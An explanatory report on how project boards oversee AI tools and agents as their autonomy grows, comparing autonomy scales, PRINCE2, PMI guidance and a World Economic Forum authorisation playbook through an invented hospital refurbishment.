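# Human Oversight of AI in Project Work as AI Autonomy Increases

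## How projects are controlled and what AI now does in them

Human oversight of AI in project work means that people check, approve and stop what an AI system does when it helps run a project. The AI might only draft a report that a manager edits before anyone else reads it, or it might change schedule dates and write to suppliers, in which case the manager may find out afterwards. How much review makes sense depends partly on the AI and partly on how people on the project already divide authority.

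### Who controls a project

A project is temporary work that an organisation sets up to produce something specific, such as a building or a new payroll system. One senior person, the sponsor, is responsible for justifying the spending and is accountable for the outcome, meaning that they must answer for it no matter who did the work. Most sizeable projects also have a project board, which authorises the project, sets its limits and makes decisions that exceed the project manager's authority. The project manager plans and runs the work from day to day on the board's behalf. A team, which often includes outside contractors, does the work. In PRINCE2, a project management method that began in the British government and is now used in many countries, the sponsor is called the executive and shares the board with people who represent the users and the suppliers.

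Boards usually divide a project into stages and authorise one stage at a time. At the end of each stage, the project manager reports what it delivered and cost and presents a plan for the next, and the board decides whether to continue. Between these decisions, the board relies on short, regular progress reports, called highlight reports in PRINCE2.

Within a stage, the project manager works to tolerances, which are the permitted deviations from targets such as cost or time. While the forecast stays within tolerance, the project manager can make decisions without asking the board. Once the forecast goes outside it, the project manager must send the board an exception report, and the board decides what to do. PRINCE2 users call this management by exception. Because the project manager reports an overspend when it is forecast, not after it happens, the board learns of the problem before most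 of the money is spent.

The invented example used throughout is a hospital refurbishing part of its building. The current stage has a budget of £3 million and a cost tolerance of 5%, so the project manager may let the stage's forecast cost rise by £150,000, to £3.15 million. If damaged pipework raises the forecast to £3.1 million, she deals with it and mentions it in her next progress report. If a contractor's revised price raises it to £3.2 million, she has to go to the board, even if the hospital has paid out only £1 million so far.

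The weak point in this arrangement is that the board depends on reports that the project manager writes. Boards therefore also use project assurance, in which someone independent of the project manager checks that the project is being run properly. On the refurbishment, this person might compare the reported costs with the purchase orders, or ask the site team whether the work reported as finished is finished.

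### Review already depends on delegation

A board that allowed no tolerance would have to approve every extra pound, and would in effect be managing the project. With a tolerance of 5%, the hospital's board saves time by giving up its say over smaller variations, but it then depends on a limit set at the right level, an honest forecast, and an independent check on both. It would depend on them much more if it widened the tolerance to 15%, or £450,000. Project managers make the same trade-off with their teams. They give a contractor with a long record on hospital sites a package of work and a weekly call, but visit a newcomer's site in person.

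People on projects are used to the idea that as more decisions are delegated, the board reviews limits, forecasts and records instead of individual decisions. AI fits into this surprisingly easily, but an AI tool can weaken the board's control even when it has no authority of its own. Suppose the refurbishment is heading for £3.2 million, but the AI that prepares the forecast has missed a £100,000 order. The project manager sees £3.1 million, which is within her tolerance, so she has no reason to tell anyone. The board then doesn't get to make a decision that the tolerance reserves for it.

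### Four kinds of AI tool

PeopleCert, the publisher of the PRINCE2 method, describes four kinds of AI tool in its PRINCE2 guidance for project managers and attaches duties to each.

The simplest is a large language model, an AI system trained to generate and transform text. Project managers use it to draft plans and progress reports, summarise long lists of risks, and look for gaps in the logic of a business case. Its output changes nothing on the project until a person uses it. In one of PeopleCert's cases, a manager on a facilities contract saved nearly eight hours by having a model draft her opening project documents, and spent the time on workshops with the people the contract affected. In another, a manager short of time pasted an AI-written highlight report into the template without checking it properly. The report did not highlight a critical delay that the team had recorded in its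 updates, and the delay came to light only later. PeopleCert presents these as real-life examples but names no organisations, so they are best read as illustrations of what can go right and wrong.

A language model can also answer from the organisation's own documents. In this method, called retrieval-augmented generation, software searches a store of approved templates, policies and lessons from past projects, then passes the relevant passages to the model with the question. The answer should then follow the organisation's rules rather than common practice elsewhere, so the main concern is whether the stored documents are current. PeopleCert describes a project manager who relied on such a tool's answer that his approach complied with company policy, until an audit found that the tool had referred to a technology policy the organisation had since replaced.

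An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps and can act through other software, for example by editing a schedule or sending an email. Most of the agents in PeopleCert's PRINCE2 guidance only monitor a stream of data and raise alerts. On a construction project, one agent detected that the team was issuing purchase orders at a rate 15% above forecast, and it warned the project manager a month before costs were predicted to exceed the agreed tolerance. The manager traced the rise to a supplier's misunderstanding of the specification and corrected it without involving the board.

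Other writers expect agents to do more. In *AI in Project Management*, Kodukula and Vinueza (2026) follow one problem, a critical component that may arrive late, through several types of AI. Their agent looks up the procurement data and the supplier's history, works out which activities the delay affects, updates the risk register, prepares a revised forecast and notifies the person who owns the risk. Most of that is reading and calculation, but the agent also acts when it updates the register, which others rely on, and when it notifies the risk owner. A project manager therefore learns little from seeing a product described as an "agent" until she knows what it can change.

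A system in which several agents work together is usually called agentic AI. A coordinating agent assigns parts of a task to specialist agents, such as those for cost, risk and schedule, and combines their results. PeopleCert calls this an emerging trend and illustrates it mainly with a draft end-of-stage report that gives the board options to proceed, delay or amend. In the late-component case, Kodukula and Vinueza describe procurement, schedule, cost, risk and resource agents that compare possible responses and send a recommendation to whoever has the right to decide. They also warn that an error in one agent can spread to the others and to the decisions based on their output.

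Kodukula and Vinueza's list of four kinds of AI differs from PeopleCert's. It has no separate category for models that answer from company documents, and it includes analytical and predictive AI, which studies past performance and estimates the chance of a late delivery at, for instance, 65%. This kind is relevant because management by exception depends on forecasts. They warn that a model can produce an exact-looking probability from poor data. In practice, one product often combines several of these abilities.

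In the invented hospital refurbishment, the project manager uses the AI in three phases. At first it drafts the progress report from the team's updates, and she corrects the draft. Later she connects it to the cost records so that it can monitor spending and warn her when the forecast nears £3.15 million. Finally she lets it reschedule contractors and notify them of their new dates. A poor draft can wait until she has time to correct it, but a contractor who receives a notice may send a crew to another site the same afternoon.

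A team can move from one phase to the next without buying anything. PeopleCert notes that alerts for tolerance breaches often come with the software a team already has, or cost an extra £5 to £15 a month. Storey, Sawhney and Pitman (2026) likewise observe in *AI in commercial property and construction report 2026*, a survey report from the Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors (RICS), that large software platforms have added AI features to existing subscriptions, so firms get them without deciding separately to buy them. A board that relies on funding requests to learn about new AI may therefore miss it.

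All of this concerns AI that helps to run a project, rather than AI that a project produces. *Stay ahead, lead the future of AI in project management*, from the Project Management Institute, a US-based professional body, similarly distinguishes using AI to manage work from managing AI-driven initiatives. If the hospital commissioned a system to read X-rays, the hard questions would be about clinical safety, and they would arise even if the project manager planned the project on paper. Only AI used to run the project raises the question of how much of a project manager's work a machine may do without review.

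### How widely project teams use AI

In detailed accounts of current use, AI mostly does preparatory work. Aschenbrenner (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Technical Project Management*, collected 26 incidents from five project managers in fields such as information technology and cybersecurity. They used AI mainly for documentation, information processing, data analysis, idea generation and preparing decisions. A sample of five is too small to show how common any use is, but notably, the main uses did not include AI taking action on the project.

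Advice from the software industry divides work between AI and people in roughly the same way. *AI in the Boardroom*, a paper from a summit held by the Association for Project Management (APM) in autumn 2025, includes a scheme by Sanj Bhayro, a general manager at the project software company Asana. AI gathers requirements, suggests priorities and staffing, and drafts the project brief, while people approve the suggestions, finalise the brief and deal with whatever blocks the work. AI also routes work for legal review, an automated step that goes a little further because it gives a colleague a task, though it is a small action and few managers would object to it.

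In its latest survey of AI adoption, the Association for Project Management (APM), the chartered body for the profession in the UK, worked with the research company Censuswide to question 1,000 UK project professionals, and 27% said that AI was fully embedded in their workflows. The most common use was predicting project outcomes (25%), followed by decision support (24%), administrative work such as summarising documents (23%) and, last, task scheduling (18%). Association Executives' *APM Research Reveals AI Fully Embedded in UK Project Delivery* reports that the results were published on 1 April 2026, but its headline overstates the finding, since only 27% of respondents described AI as fully embedded.

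APM's *AI use in Project Management nearly doubles in just two years* reports a figure that people quote more often, from an earlier survey of 1,000 professionals who answered for their organisations. In that survey, 70% said their organisation currently used AI, up from 36% in 2023, while 29% said it planned to and 1% said neither. PM Global's *UK Project Management Sector Embraces AI as Use Nearly Doubles* covered the survey on 10 September 2025.

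The 70% and 27% figures are compatible, since an organisation can use AI somewhere without its project managers regarding it as fully part of their work. But the three surveys do not form a trend line. APM had already announced in January 2025 that seven in ten project managers had integrated AI into their everyday processes (Wired-Gov, *Seven in 10 project managers benefit from AI implementation, APM finds*, 2025). Plotting the three results on one graph would wrongly suggest that use stood still for most of 2025 and then fell sharply.

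The RICS data are also a reason to treat "fully embedded" with caution. Storey and colleagues received 1,883 responses from construction professionals worldwide in the first quarter of 2026. 39% reported early pilots, 19% regular use in specific processes, and only about 4% widespread or full integration. Among APM's construction respondents, 28% called AI fully embedded. The questions differ, because RICS asked about the organisation and APM asked about people's own workflows. The gap is harder to explain because Storey and colleagues found the UK to be the most cautious region in their survey. Many of APM's respondents probably meant that they use AI every day, which is a much weaker claim.

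APM's published figures do not separate AI that acts from AI that advises. In the 2025 survey, half of the respondents whose organisations used AI named "task and schedule automation" among the functions that had benefited most. A manager could give that answer whether the software proposes a new schedule or changes the schedule and notifies the contractors.

Khaleej Times' *AI in construction* (2026) comes closest to giving a figure for agent use. It reports a survey of 2,330 construction professionals by PlanRadar, a company that sells an AI-powered construction platform. One in five had built AI into their work processes through automated workflows or AI agents. PlanRadar counts the two together, and an automated workflow may be only a rule that forwards overdue items, so the share using agents that act could be far below a fifth. On a scale from −100 to +100, respondents' confidence in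 AI averaged +43 for tasks in which it prepares the work or advises, but +20 for tasks in which it makes the decision, such as signing off the repair of a defect.

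## Autonomy, authority and consequence

To decide how closely to supervise an AI system, a project board has to know about its autonomy, its authority and the consequence of its mistakes. The board could not decide this from even an exact count of the AI agents on construction projects, because an agent that labels site photographs and one that orders steel would each count once. People often treat autonomy, authority and consequence as one thing because they tend to increase together.

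Autonomy is how much an AI system does, in steps or hours, before a person decides what happens next. Authority is what the system is permitted and technically able to change, spend or send. Consequence is how much harm a wrong output or action would cause, and how hard it would be to undo.

An agent can sometimes do things it isn't permitted to do. Suppose the hospital's instructions tell an agent to leave the schedule alone, but the agent's software account lets it edit the schedule. If the agent misreads the instructions, it could move a date, and only a restriction on the account would prevent that.

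Consequence depends more on the action and its setting than on the AI, and it is separate from the likelihood of an error. A wrong steel order costs the hospital the same whether the agent that placed it errs once a year or once a week, although the hospital would sensibly check the less reliable agent more often.

### Changing one property at a time

Autonomy, authority and consequence can vary separately. For example, the project manager on a hospital refurbishment can set an agent that reschedules contractors to stop after each date change and wait for her, or to work through forty changes overnight and leave her a list. The agent has much more autonomy in the second setting, but its authority is the same because it uses the same software accounts, and one wrong date for the electricians does the same damage. However, an overnight run could produce forty wrong dates, and the case for extra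 oversight rests largely on that possibility.

She could also let the agent rename photographs in the site archive. That would add to its authority, but the agent would stop to check with her just as often, and its worst possible mistake would still be a wrong notice to a contractor.

The consequences of an agent's mistake can change even when its software stays the same. If the agent wrongly reschedules decorators who are due in three months, a phone call can correct the mistake. If it wrongly reschedules engineers the evening before they are due to work on a ward's oxygen supply, the hospital may already have moved the ward's patients out unnecessarily.

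*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) gives a starker pair of examples. One agent can use only a calculator but runs continuously in the background, processing large volumes of figures without supervision. Another has many tools but stops to ask for feedback. The calculator agent has more autonomy, while the other has more of what the paper calls agency, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. An agent's tools limit its agency, so agency is close to the technical side of authority.

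### Scales of autonomy

The best-known scale comes from underwater engineering. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people remotely control undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms, including semi-autonomous systems that a person supervises rather than steers. Its scale has ten levels, which most readers know in the wording of *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000). The levels, in paraphrase, are as follows.

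| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person decides and does everything |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request |
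| 9 | Acts, and itself determines whether to inform the person |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person |

For a project manager, the important boundary is between levels 5 and 6. If she is off sick, a notice to a contractor waits for her approval at level 5 but goes out without it at level 6. Although the levels are numbered as a single sequence, they describe different things. Levels 2 to 4 concern the advice a person receives, levels 5 and 6 concern consent, and levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the person finds out afterwards.

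A single number also does not show which part of the work the computer does. Parasuraman and colleagues therefore split automation into four functions, each with its own level: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do and acting. The agent that monitors the refurbishment's spending would score high on acquiring and analysing information, low on deciding and zero on acting. The agent that reschedules contractors would score high on all four.

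Parasuraman and colleagues intended their model to help designers choose which functions to automate and how far. They proposed judging each choice first by its effect on people, including their workload, situation awareness, complacency and loss of skills. Designers would then consider the automation's reliability and the possible consequences of its decisions and actions. In 2000, the model thus already treated consequence as a separate consideration that designers could not infer from the level of automation.

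The four functions are harder to separate in project work than in theory. If an AI system ranks three responses to a late delivery and puts the cheapest first, it has arguably made part of the decision. In a published exchange, Jamieson and Skraaning also agreed with the researcher David Kaber that existing models of this kind may not describe how operators behave in complex systems.

Other critics objected to the idea of levels itself. The Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, recommended abandoning efforts to define levels of autonomy and developing a reference framework instead. Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues drew on the Board's findings in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (2013). Their myths include the beliefs that autonomy has clearly separated levels and that it has only one dimension. They distinguish self-sufficiency, roughly a machine's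 ability to manage without help, from self-directedness, its freedom from outside control. An agent may be able to finish a schedule by itself and still have to wait for permission at every step.

### Five roles for the user

Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without user involvement. Their scale has five levels of autonomy, each named after the role left to the user. Suppose the refurbishment's ventilation units will arrive two weeks late.

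At the first level, the project manager is an operator. She works out the new sequence of work herself and asks the AI for parts of it, such as a list of the contractors affected. At the second, she is a collaborator. She and the agent divide the replanning, and she can edit its work or take over a task. At the third, she is a consultant. The agent leads and asks for her views on matters such as which ward should reopen first. She can comment, pause the agent or ask for changes, but she may have no way to edit the result directly.

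At the fourth level she is an approver, and she hears from the agent only when it can't continue without her, such as when it needs a password or reaches an action that she listed in advance as needing her agreement. At the fifth level she is an observer. She can read the activity log and use an emergency off-switch, but has no other control.

The role names can be misleading. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), which compares published definitions and scales, describes another scale with a consultant level, but on that scale the AI is the consultant and works only when a person calls on it. A supplier who advertises a "consultant-level" agent could be using either scale.

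Feng and colleagues define an agent's user as whoever issues the request, which can be another AI agent. A cost agent that collaborates closely with a coordinating agent might therefore sit at their second level of autonomy, even though no person sees its work until the end. The definition of autonomy used here counts only decisions by people, so under it the cost agent has high autonomy. A board that asks a supplier about an agent's level should also ask whether the user is a person.

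### Autonomy as a design choice

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* mainly argues that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability, meaning how well it performs. To support this, Feng and colleagues describe how an agent with the same model, tools and computer would handle the same request at each of the paper's five levels of autonomy. The request is for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. At the first level, the user plans the research and the agent suggests search terms. At the fifth, the agent plans the research, finds data, writes code and produces a finished report.

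The researchers only sketched the five versions; they did not build and compare them. The sketches show that the choice exists, which is enough to support the claim, but they don't show that an agent works equally well at every level.

*Defining AI Agents* also describes a rival framework, by Morris and colleagues, in which higher levels of autonomy become available as AI grows more capable. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because capability affects which settings are wise, but someone still has to choose the setting. A project manager can always make a capable agent stop and wait. She can also let a weak one run unattended, which may be fine for a simple, well-defined task but would be reckless for a difficult one. The developer decides which settings the product has, and the manager picks one. *Toward Agentic Software Project Management* (Assalaarachchi, Masood and colleagues,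 2026) adapts the five levels into working modes for software projects.

An agent's autonomy is harder to separate from its capability when testers try to measure it. Feng and colleagues propose a test in which an agent first attempts a set of tasks with no user involvement. If it reaches a chosen success threshold, it counts as level five. If it fails, the testers add approvals, then consultation, and so on until it succeeds, and the involvement it needed determines its level. But an agent may fail the first round because it isn't good enough, or because its developer designed it to wait for approval. The score alone doesn't distinguish the two, so testers would have to look at why the agent stopped.

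### Three cases from the refurbishment

Three tools on the refurbishment make it difficult for the board to rank its AI tools by autonomy and give the most review to the most autonomous.

The first is an agent with read-only access that works from seven in the evening until seven in the morning. It compares invoices, purchase orders and delivery notes, then leaves the project manager a list of mismatches. It takes thousands of steps without her and would rank near the top of any autonomy scale based on user involvement. But it can't alter a record or write to a supplier, so the direct result of an error is an inaccurate list. She should check the list against a few records she knows, because a missed £100,000 order could still distort her forecast, but nobody needs to monitor the agent overnight.

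Read-only access has its own risks. The records may include confidential prices or staff details, and the agent costs money to run. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a playbook for organisations adopting agents, warns that repeated tool calls and planning loops can generate unintended costs, and suggests spending caps. These are reasons to restrict what the agent can read and spend, whatever its level of autonomy.

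In the second case, the project manager asks a language model to draft a contract clause on late completion. In a single step, the model writes one that sets the compensation the contractor must pay for delay at £2,000 a week. She pastes it into the contract and both sides sign. The hospital loses £20,000 for every week that the ward stays closed, so a ten-week delay would cost it £200,000 and bring in £20,000 in compensation. The £180,000 shortfall is more than the stage's whole cost tolerance. The hospital could change the clause only if the contractor agreed.

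The model had about as little autonomy as possible, since it produced one paragraph and stopped, and it had no authority. A person decided to use the clause without comparing the figure with the hospital's losses, though a defender of the ranking could still count her decision as oversight. The clause needed a review by someone who knew those losses and understood construction contracts, but the model's low autonomy did not indicate that need.

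The third tool drafts delay notices to contractors, and someone switches on a setting that sends each notice automatically. The model and the wording stay the same, but the tool's authority increases because it can now send messages in the hospital's name. The consequences of its errors also increase, because a contractor may act on a wrong notice before anyone corrects it.

How much the tool's autonomy has increased depends on the measure. It now takes two steps instead of one, and it still runs for only a few seconds. But it has jumped from level 4 to level 7 or higher on Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale, because that scale is based on consent. A board that measured autonomy by how long the tool runs unattended would miss this change.

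*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) sets out a protocol that defines autonomy independently of permission to act, but its levels A1 and A3 still differ partly in authority. At A1, an AI system can analyse and recommend but can't itself cause a consequential effect, while at A3 it can carry out consequential actions within limits. The overlap is hard to avoid because a tool that sends the notice is both taking one more step without a person and doing something it previously could not do.

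### Does more autonomy require more oversight?

Many governance schemes assume that it does. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for sorting an organisation's own agents by risk, adopts the five levels of Feng and colleagues and adds that higher levels demand correspondingly more rigorous controls. The reasoning behind this view can be set out in four premises:

1. The more an AI system does before a person decides what happens next, the further an error can travel before anyone sees it.
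2. An error that travels further does more harm.
3. Oversight reduces that harm.
4. The amount of oversight should be in proportion to the harm it could prevent.

If all four hold, more autonomy requires more oversight.

The first is nearly true by definition, but it leaves out checks that don't need a person. For example, scheduling software could refuse any change that books two contractors into the same room on the same day. The World Economic Forum accepts fixed software rules of this kind as checkpoints when the volume of actions is high.

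The argument depends mostly on its second premise. Feng and colleagues observe that simple errors can compound over many steps when no user intervenes. If the rescheduling agent misreads the delivery date of the ventilation units, it moves the electricians to the wrong week, then moves the plasterers to follow them, then books an inspection of walls that won't have been built by then. Each step is reasonable given the one before. Human-factors slides on a NASA training site make the similar general point that a higher degree of automation brings greater benefits when it works and greater problems when it fails.

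But compounding errors cause harm only if the agent's steps affect something. The night-time reader takes far more steps than the rescheduling agent, yet all its errors end up in a list that the project manager reads before she acts. Feng and colleagues similarly allow that carefully developing even a fully autonomous agent may be justified if its actions can't affect anything outside a closed environment. The second premise therefore holds if authority and consequence stay the same, but may not otherwise.

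The third premise is a claim about how people behave, so reasoning alone can't settle it. Feng and colleagues suggest that approvers may rubber-stamp requests, and that users may introduce errors into work too complex for them to follow. They also compare an agent that can earn money by itself with one that needs a user's simple approval first. In practice, the risks are similar if the user just agrees, even though a safety framework might class the second agent as safer. On the refurbishment, a manager who clicks "approve" forty times without reading provides almost no oversight.

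Few people would dispute the fourth premise, but it undermines the simple ranking. If oversight depends on harm, then autonomy matters only to the extent that it adds to harm, and authority and consequence have to be considered too.

A narrower rule still holds. If two AI systems are equally reliable, have the same authority and do work of the same consequence, the one that does more between human decisions needs more oversight, provided the oversight works. This helps a project manager who is about to let her agent make forty changes in a run instead of one. It doesn't help her decide whether to spend an hour on the night-time reader or on the contract clause, and in that case the clause should come first.

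### When fewer human decisions are the point

Even the narrower rule faces an objection. High autonomy means, by definition, that people decide less often. If the board responds to the agent's overnight runs by requiring the project manager to approve every change, oversight increases, but the agent is no longer highly autonomous. "More autonomy requires more oversight" would then amount to advice against autonomy, which is sometimes good advice but doesn't explain how to oversee an agent that runs overnight.

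The objection holds for one kind of oversight, decisions that interrupt the work. But people can also set limits and test the agent before the work starts. At the approver level of Feng and colleagues, for example, the user can specify in advance which actions will need approval. During the work, people can watch, which doesn't reduce the agent's autonomy until someone steps in. After the work ends, they can inspect the results and reverse mistakes.

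On the refurbishment, approving forty changes at three minutes each takes the project manager two hours a night. She might instead spend sixteen hours once, deciding how far the agent may move a date and testing it on last month's schedule, and then twenty minutes each morning checking a sample of its changes. This would save her an hour and forty minutes a day, so she would recover the sixteen hours after ten days. She would make fewer decisions but set more written limits and do more testing. Whether that is more oversight or less depends on which of these one counts, so a board's request for "more oversight" is ambiguous unless it specifies which.

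Checking an agent's actions afterwards works only if mistakes can be corrected before they cause harm, so the harder an action is to undo, the less a later check can replace an earlier one. The morning sample will catch a wrong date for next month in time, but it comes too late for a notice that went out at midnight and sent a crew to another site at six. The hospital has to prevent that mistake before the notice goes out, either by requiring the project manager's approval or by removing the agent's ability to send it. Requiring approval reduces the agent's autonomy for that one action, while removing the ability reduces its authority but still lets it replan all night.

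### The World Economic Forum's playbook

Most of the scales above describe how a person and a machine share work. The World Economic Forum, in its playbook with the consultancy Capgemini, starts instead from what an organisation has authorised an agent to do. It argues that organisations increasingly know what their agents can do but lack a consistent way to decide what each one is allowed to do in a particular workflow.

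It defines autonomy as the degree to which an agent determines how to pursue an objective, sets its own sub-goals and acts without real-time human direction. This is slightly broader than counting what happens between human decisions, because it includes the agent's freedom to choose its method. Authority covers permission to read, write, execute, communicate or transact, as well as the power to represent the organisation and, where explicitly granted, to make binding commitments. On a building project, an agent that tells a contractor about a new date is representing the hospital, while one that accepts the contractor's revised price is committing the hospital to pay.

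The World Economic Forum addresses consequence with the term "consequential events", meaning outputs with a significant legal, financial, safety, reputational or similar impact. The term has no degrees, because an event is either on the list or not, but the organisation also records how reversible each event is.

These definitions feed into a document called the Agent Capability and Authorization Profile, which covers one agent system in one workflow. An agent that the hospital uses on two different workflows could therefore have two profiles with different limits. Within the document, the organisation fills in three separate records:

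- The autonomy profile states how far ahead the agent may plan, what it may remember and what should make it slow down.
- The authority profile lists what it may read, change, send, export and spend.
- The register of consequential events gives, for each action, the reason it matters, whether anyone can reverse it, what check applies, who approves it and who hears about problems.

The rescheduling agent's autonomy profile might allow it to plan six weeks ahead. Its authority profile might allow it to edit the schedule and email contractors but not change an order. The register would list "Notify a contractor of a date within three days" as hard to reverse and name the project manager as approver. If the hospital later let the agent plan ten weeks ahead, the autonomy profile would change, but the authority profile and the register might not.

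The separation matters because, as the World Economic Forum points out, the same agent can pose very different risks depending on whether it can send external messages, modify records, export data or trigger payments. The Forum also has a rule that when one agent calls on another, the second may do only what both are authorised to do. Suppose a coordinating agent may read the schedule and send emails, and a schedule agent may read and edit the schedule. When the coordinating agent calls on the schedule agent, the schedule agent may read the schedule but not edit it. Without this rule, the coordinating agent could change dates through the schedule agent despite having no authority to edit the schedule itself.

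The playbook draws on workshops, meetings and interviews with practitioners to propose a method, but it doesn't report results. It doesn't compare projects that kept the three records with projects that didn't, so the argument for the method depends on its reasoning.

The World Economic Forum's rule for when formal control should begin fits that reasoning well. Staff may build agents for themselves, but these should enter the formal process when they begin to interact with the organisation's systems, operate across teams or take consequential actions. None of these triggers depends on how long an agent runs unattended. If the tool that sends delay notices is part of an agent, switching on automatic sending would bring it under formal control. The contract clause would probably remain outside that control, because a language model that writes one paragraph on request isn't an agent and so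 would have no profile. The hospital would have to catch the mistake in the clause through its ordinary contract review.

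## How project management methods classify AI involvement

The organisations behind the main project management methods now sort AI use into classes or set rules for reviewing it. They mostly sort by factors such as the difficulty of the task, the kind of software or the organisation's experience with AI, rather than by autonomy, authority or consequence. As a result, one method treats a progress report as routine while another requires a check of every figure in it. Two groups of researchers have proposed schemes that come closer to sorting by autonomy, but neither has tested its scheme on a live project.

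### PMI: the difficulty of the task

The Project Management Institute (PMI) published *Shaping the Future of Project Management With AI* in 2023, about a year after the release of ChatGPT. PMI's research at the time found that only about 20% of project managers had good or extensive practical experience with AI tools, while 49% had little or none. The publication was therefore largely a guide to where beginners could use generative AI, which produces new text, images or other content. It places tasks on a graph by their complexity and the degree of human intervention. Its rule is that more complex tasks need more human intervention.

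*Don’t Wait to Make Your AI Move* (2023), a post on PMI's community site, describes three classes of AI involvement. Automation covers simple tasks that need little intervention, such as generating reports, summarising meeting notes and doing calculations. A team can reuse a standard prompt for such a task across projects. Assistance covers work such as drafting a cost-benefit analysis or a schedule. An experienced person must refine and test the output before it is complete, which PMI expects to take a moderate amount of input. Augmentation covers strategic work, such as a business case or a decision with many interdependent variables. People still do most of this work and consult the tool repeatedly for ideas and analysis.

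PMI has since included the scheme as Appendix X3 in the eighth edition of its main handbook, *A Guide to the Project Management Body of Knowledge (PMBOK® Guide)* (2026). Project Management Compass' *Inside PMBOK® 8*, a summary for practitioners, gives some of the newer examples. Under automation, AI can schedule a meeting, transcribe it, pick out the decisions and write the minutes. Under assistance, it can build a risk register or a schedule with buffers. Under augmentation, it can help leaders choose which projects to pursue, or analyse emails and meeting notes to estimate how stakeholders feel. In all three classes, the appendix requires that people always check information from an AI, because it may be incorrect, biased or irrelevant, so even work that needs "little intervention" needs some.

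"Intervention" covers both helping to produce something and checking it afterwards. In augmentation, the project manager intervenes a lot because the tool can't write a good business case without her, but her contribution to the business case isn't an independent check on it. In automation, she intervenes little because the tool can write an acceptable report with little help. A report that is easy to write can still do damage if it is wrong, as when a missed £100,000 order hid a breach from the hospital's board.

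The complexity of a task also depends on the tool. Vargas, who hosts a podcast on project management, says he now uses a simple prompt to fill in a project's whole plan, including its schedule and budget. PMI puts scheduling under assistance, but a manager whose tool produces a decent schedule on the first attempt will be tempted to treat scheduling as automation, even though a wrong date still does as much harm. Vargas warns that today's examples of augmentation may be routine in a year, but PMI usually updates the guide every four years.

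### PMI's AI standard: principles instead of classes

In June 2026 PMI published a much longer document, *The Standard for Artificial Intelligence in Portfolio, Program and Project Management*. The American National Standards Institute has approved the 275-page standard, which covers single projects, programs (groups of related projects) and portfolios (all the projects and programs an organisation has chosen to fund). PMI designed it not to depend on any particular technology so that it would stay relevant as tools change.

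The standard has eight principles and five performance domains, which Walch (2026), in *The New AI Standard*, lists. The principles are:

- strategic value
- risk
- governance and compliance
- people and culture
- ethics and professional responsibility
- stakeholder engagement
- optimisation and innovation
- data quality

The domains apply these principles to managing stakeholder expectations, defining the AI's purpose, building reliable, good-quality systems, carrying out the organisation's AI strategy, and dealing with risk and uncertainty. Both lists set out what a manager should consider, but neither classifies AI systems. Data quality, for instance, matters as much for a model that drafts reports as for an agent that changes project dates. PMI's public descriptions of the standard don't mention autonomy levels.

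The standard includes review practices that PMI calls "human-in-the-loop." PMI uses the term for reviewing AI outputs, deciding which to escalate, and deciding when to accept or override a recommendation. Others often use it more narrowly, for a control under which nothing takes effect until a person agrees.

Walch, PMI's director of AI engagement, argues that oversight in many organisations is reactive. Someone looks at an output just before it goes out, or checks a recommendation because it seems questionable. The second check is especially weak because a wrong figure in a well-written report may not seem questionable. Walch wants organisations to decide in advance where human judgement is mandatory, where uncertain or incomplete outputs should go, and who is accountable for each decision. Walch also wants them to collect feedback to improve the process. On the refurbishment, the hospital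 might require the project manager's judgement before any contractor receives a new date, and send the cost forecast to a cost consultant whenever purchase records are missing.

This is better than reacting to whatever looks wrong, and it will stay current longer than a list of tasks, but the hospital still has to choose the points. Walch describes two teams in one organisation, one that relies heavily on automation and one that insists on strict review, and presents the standard as a remedy. Both teams could follow the same eight principles and still choose different points, so the organisation has to write down its own list of points.

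### PRINCE2: the kind of tool

PeopleCert's PRINCE2 paper classifies AI involvement by type of software. It covers four kinds of tool, and for three of them it lists what the project manager must still do and what the project board and project assurance should watch for.

| Kind of tool | The project manager must still | The board and project assurance should watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Large language model | Check all facts, figures and assumptions; adapt the text to the project; own it and sign it off | Polished text that hides weak logic; summaries that nobody can trace to the source records; a manager who has become a passive reviewer |
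| Model that answers from company documents | Keep the documents current and approved; record deliberate departures from the standard approach; understand the reason for each compliance warning | Neglected documents; people who treat the tool as infallible; managers who follow rules they don't understand |
| AI agent | Find the cause of each alert and decide what to do; send an exception report when a breach is forecast; log the alerts and the decisions | Too many low-value alerts; managers who wait for an alert before looking into a problem; forecasts that nobody can explain |
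| Agentic AI | No separate list; the manager recommends and the board authorises | No separate list |

The scheme's most useful feature is that its duties reflect how each kind of tool tends to fail. A language model can produce fluent prose that contains factual errors, so the manager checks the output. A tool that draws on company documents can repeat an outdated policy, so she also needs someone to maintain the documents. An agent can send so many alerts that she stops reading them, so its settings need as much attention as its messages.

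PeopleCert illustrates the last problem with an agent that kept warning of "increased risk sentiment" because of words in the team's chat, so the manager started to ignore it. A colleague had logged a serious risk about a key person's availability, but the agent was too poorly configured to raise an alert, and the risk became a real problem. In another example, a tool with access to company documents warned a manager that his approach to risk was too light for a project of that budget, and he corrected it before assurance reviewed the plan. Like PeopleCert's other unnamed cases, these are only illustrations.

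PeopleCert defines an agent as software that can trigger alerts or actions, but the manager's duties it lists for agents are almost all about alerts. The manager has to "decide on the corrective action", which, taken literally, rules out an agent that reschedules contractors by itself. If the hospital allows such an agent anyway, it will find no duty to limit what the agent can change or to provide a way to reverse its mistakes. Elsewhere, PeopleCert advises managers to personalise all critical communications, because automated messages erode trust. That advice would apply to an agent that emails contractors, however good its schedule is.

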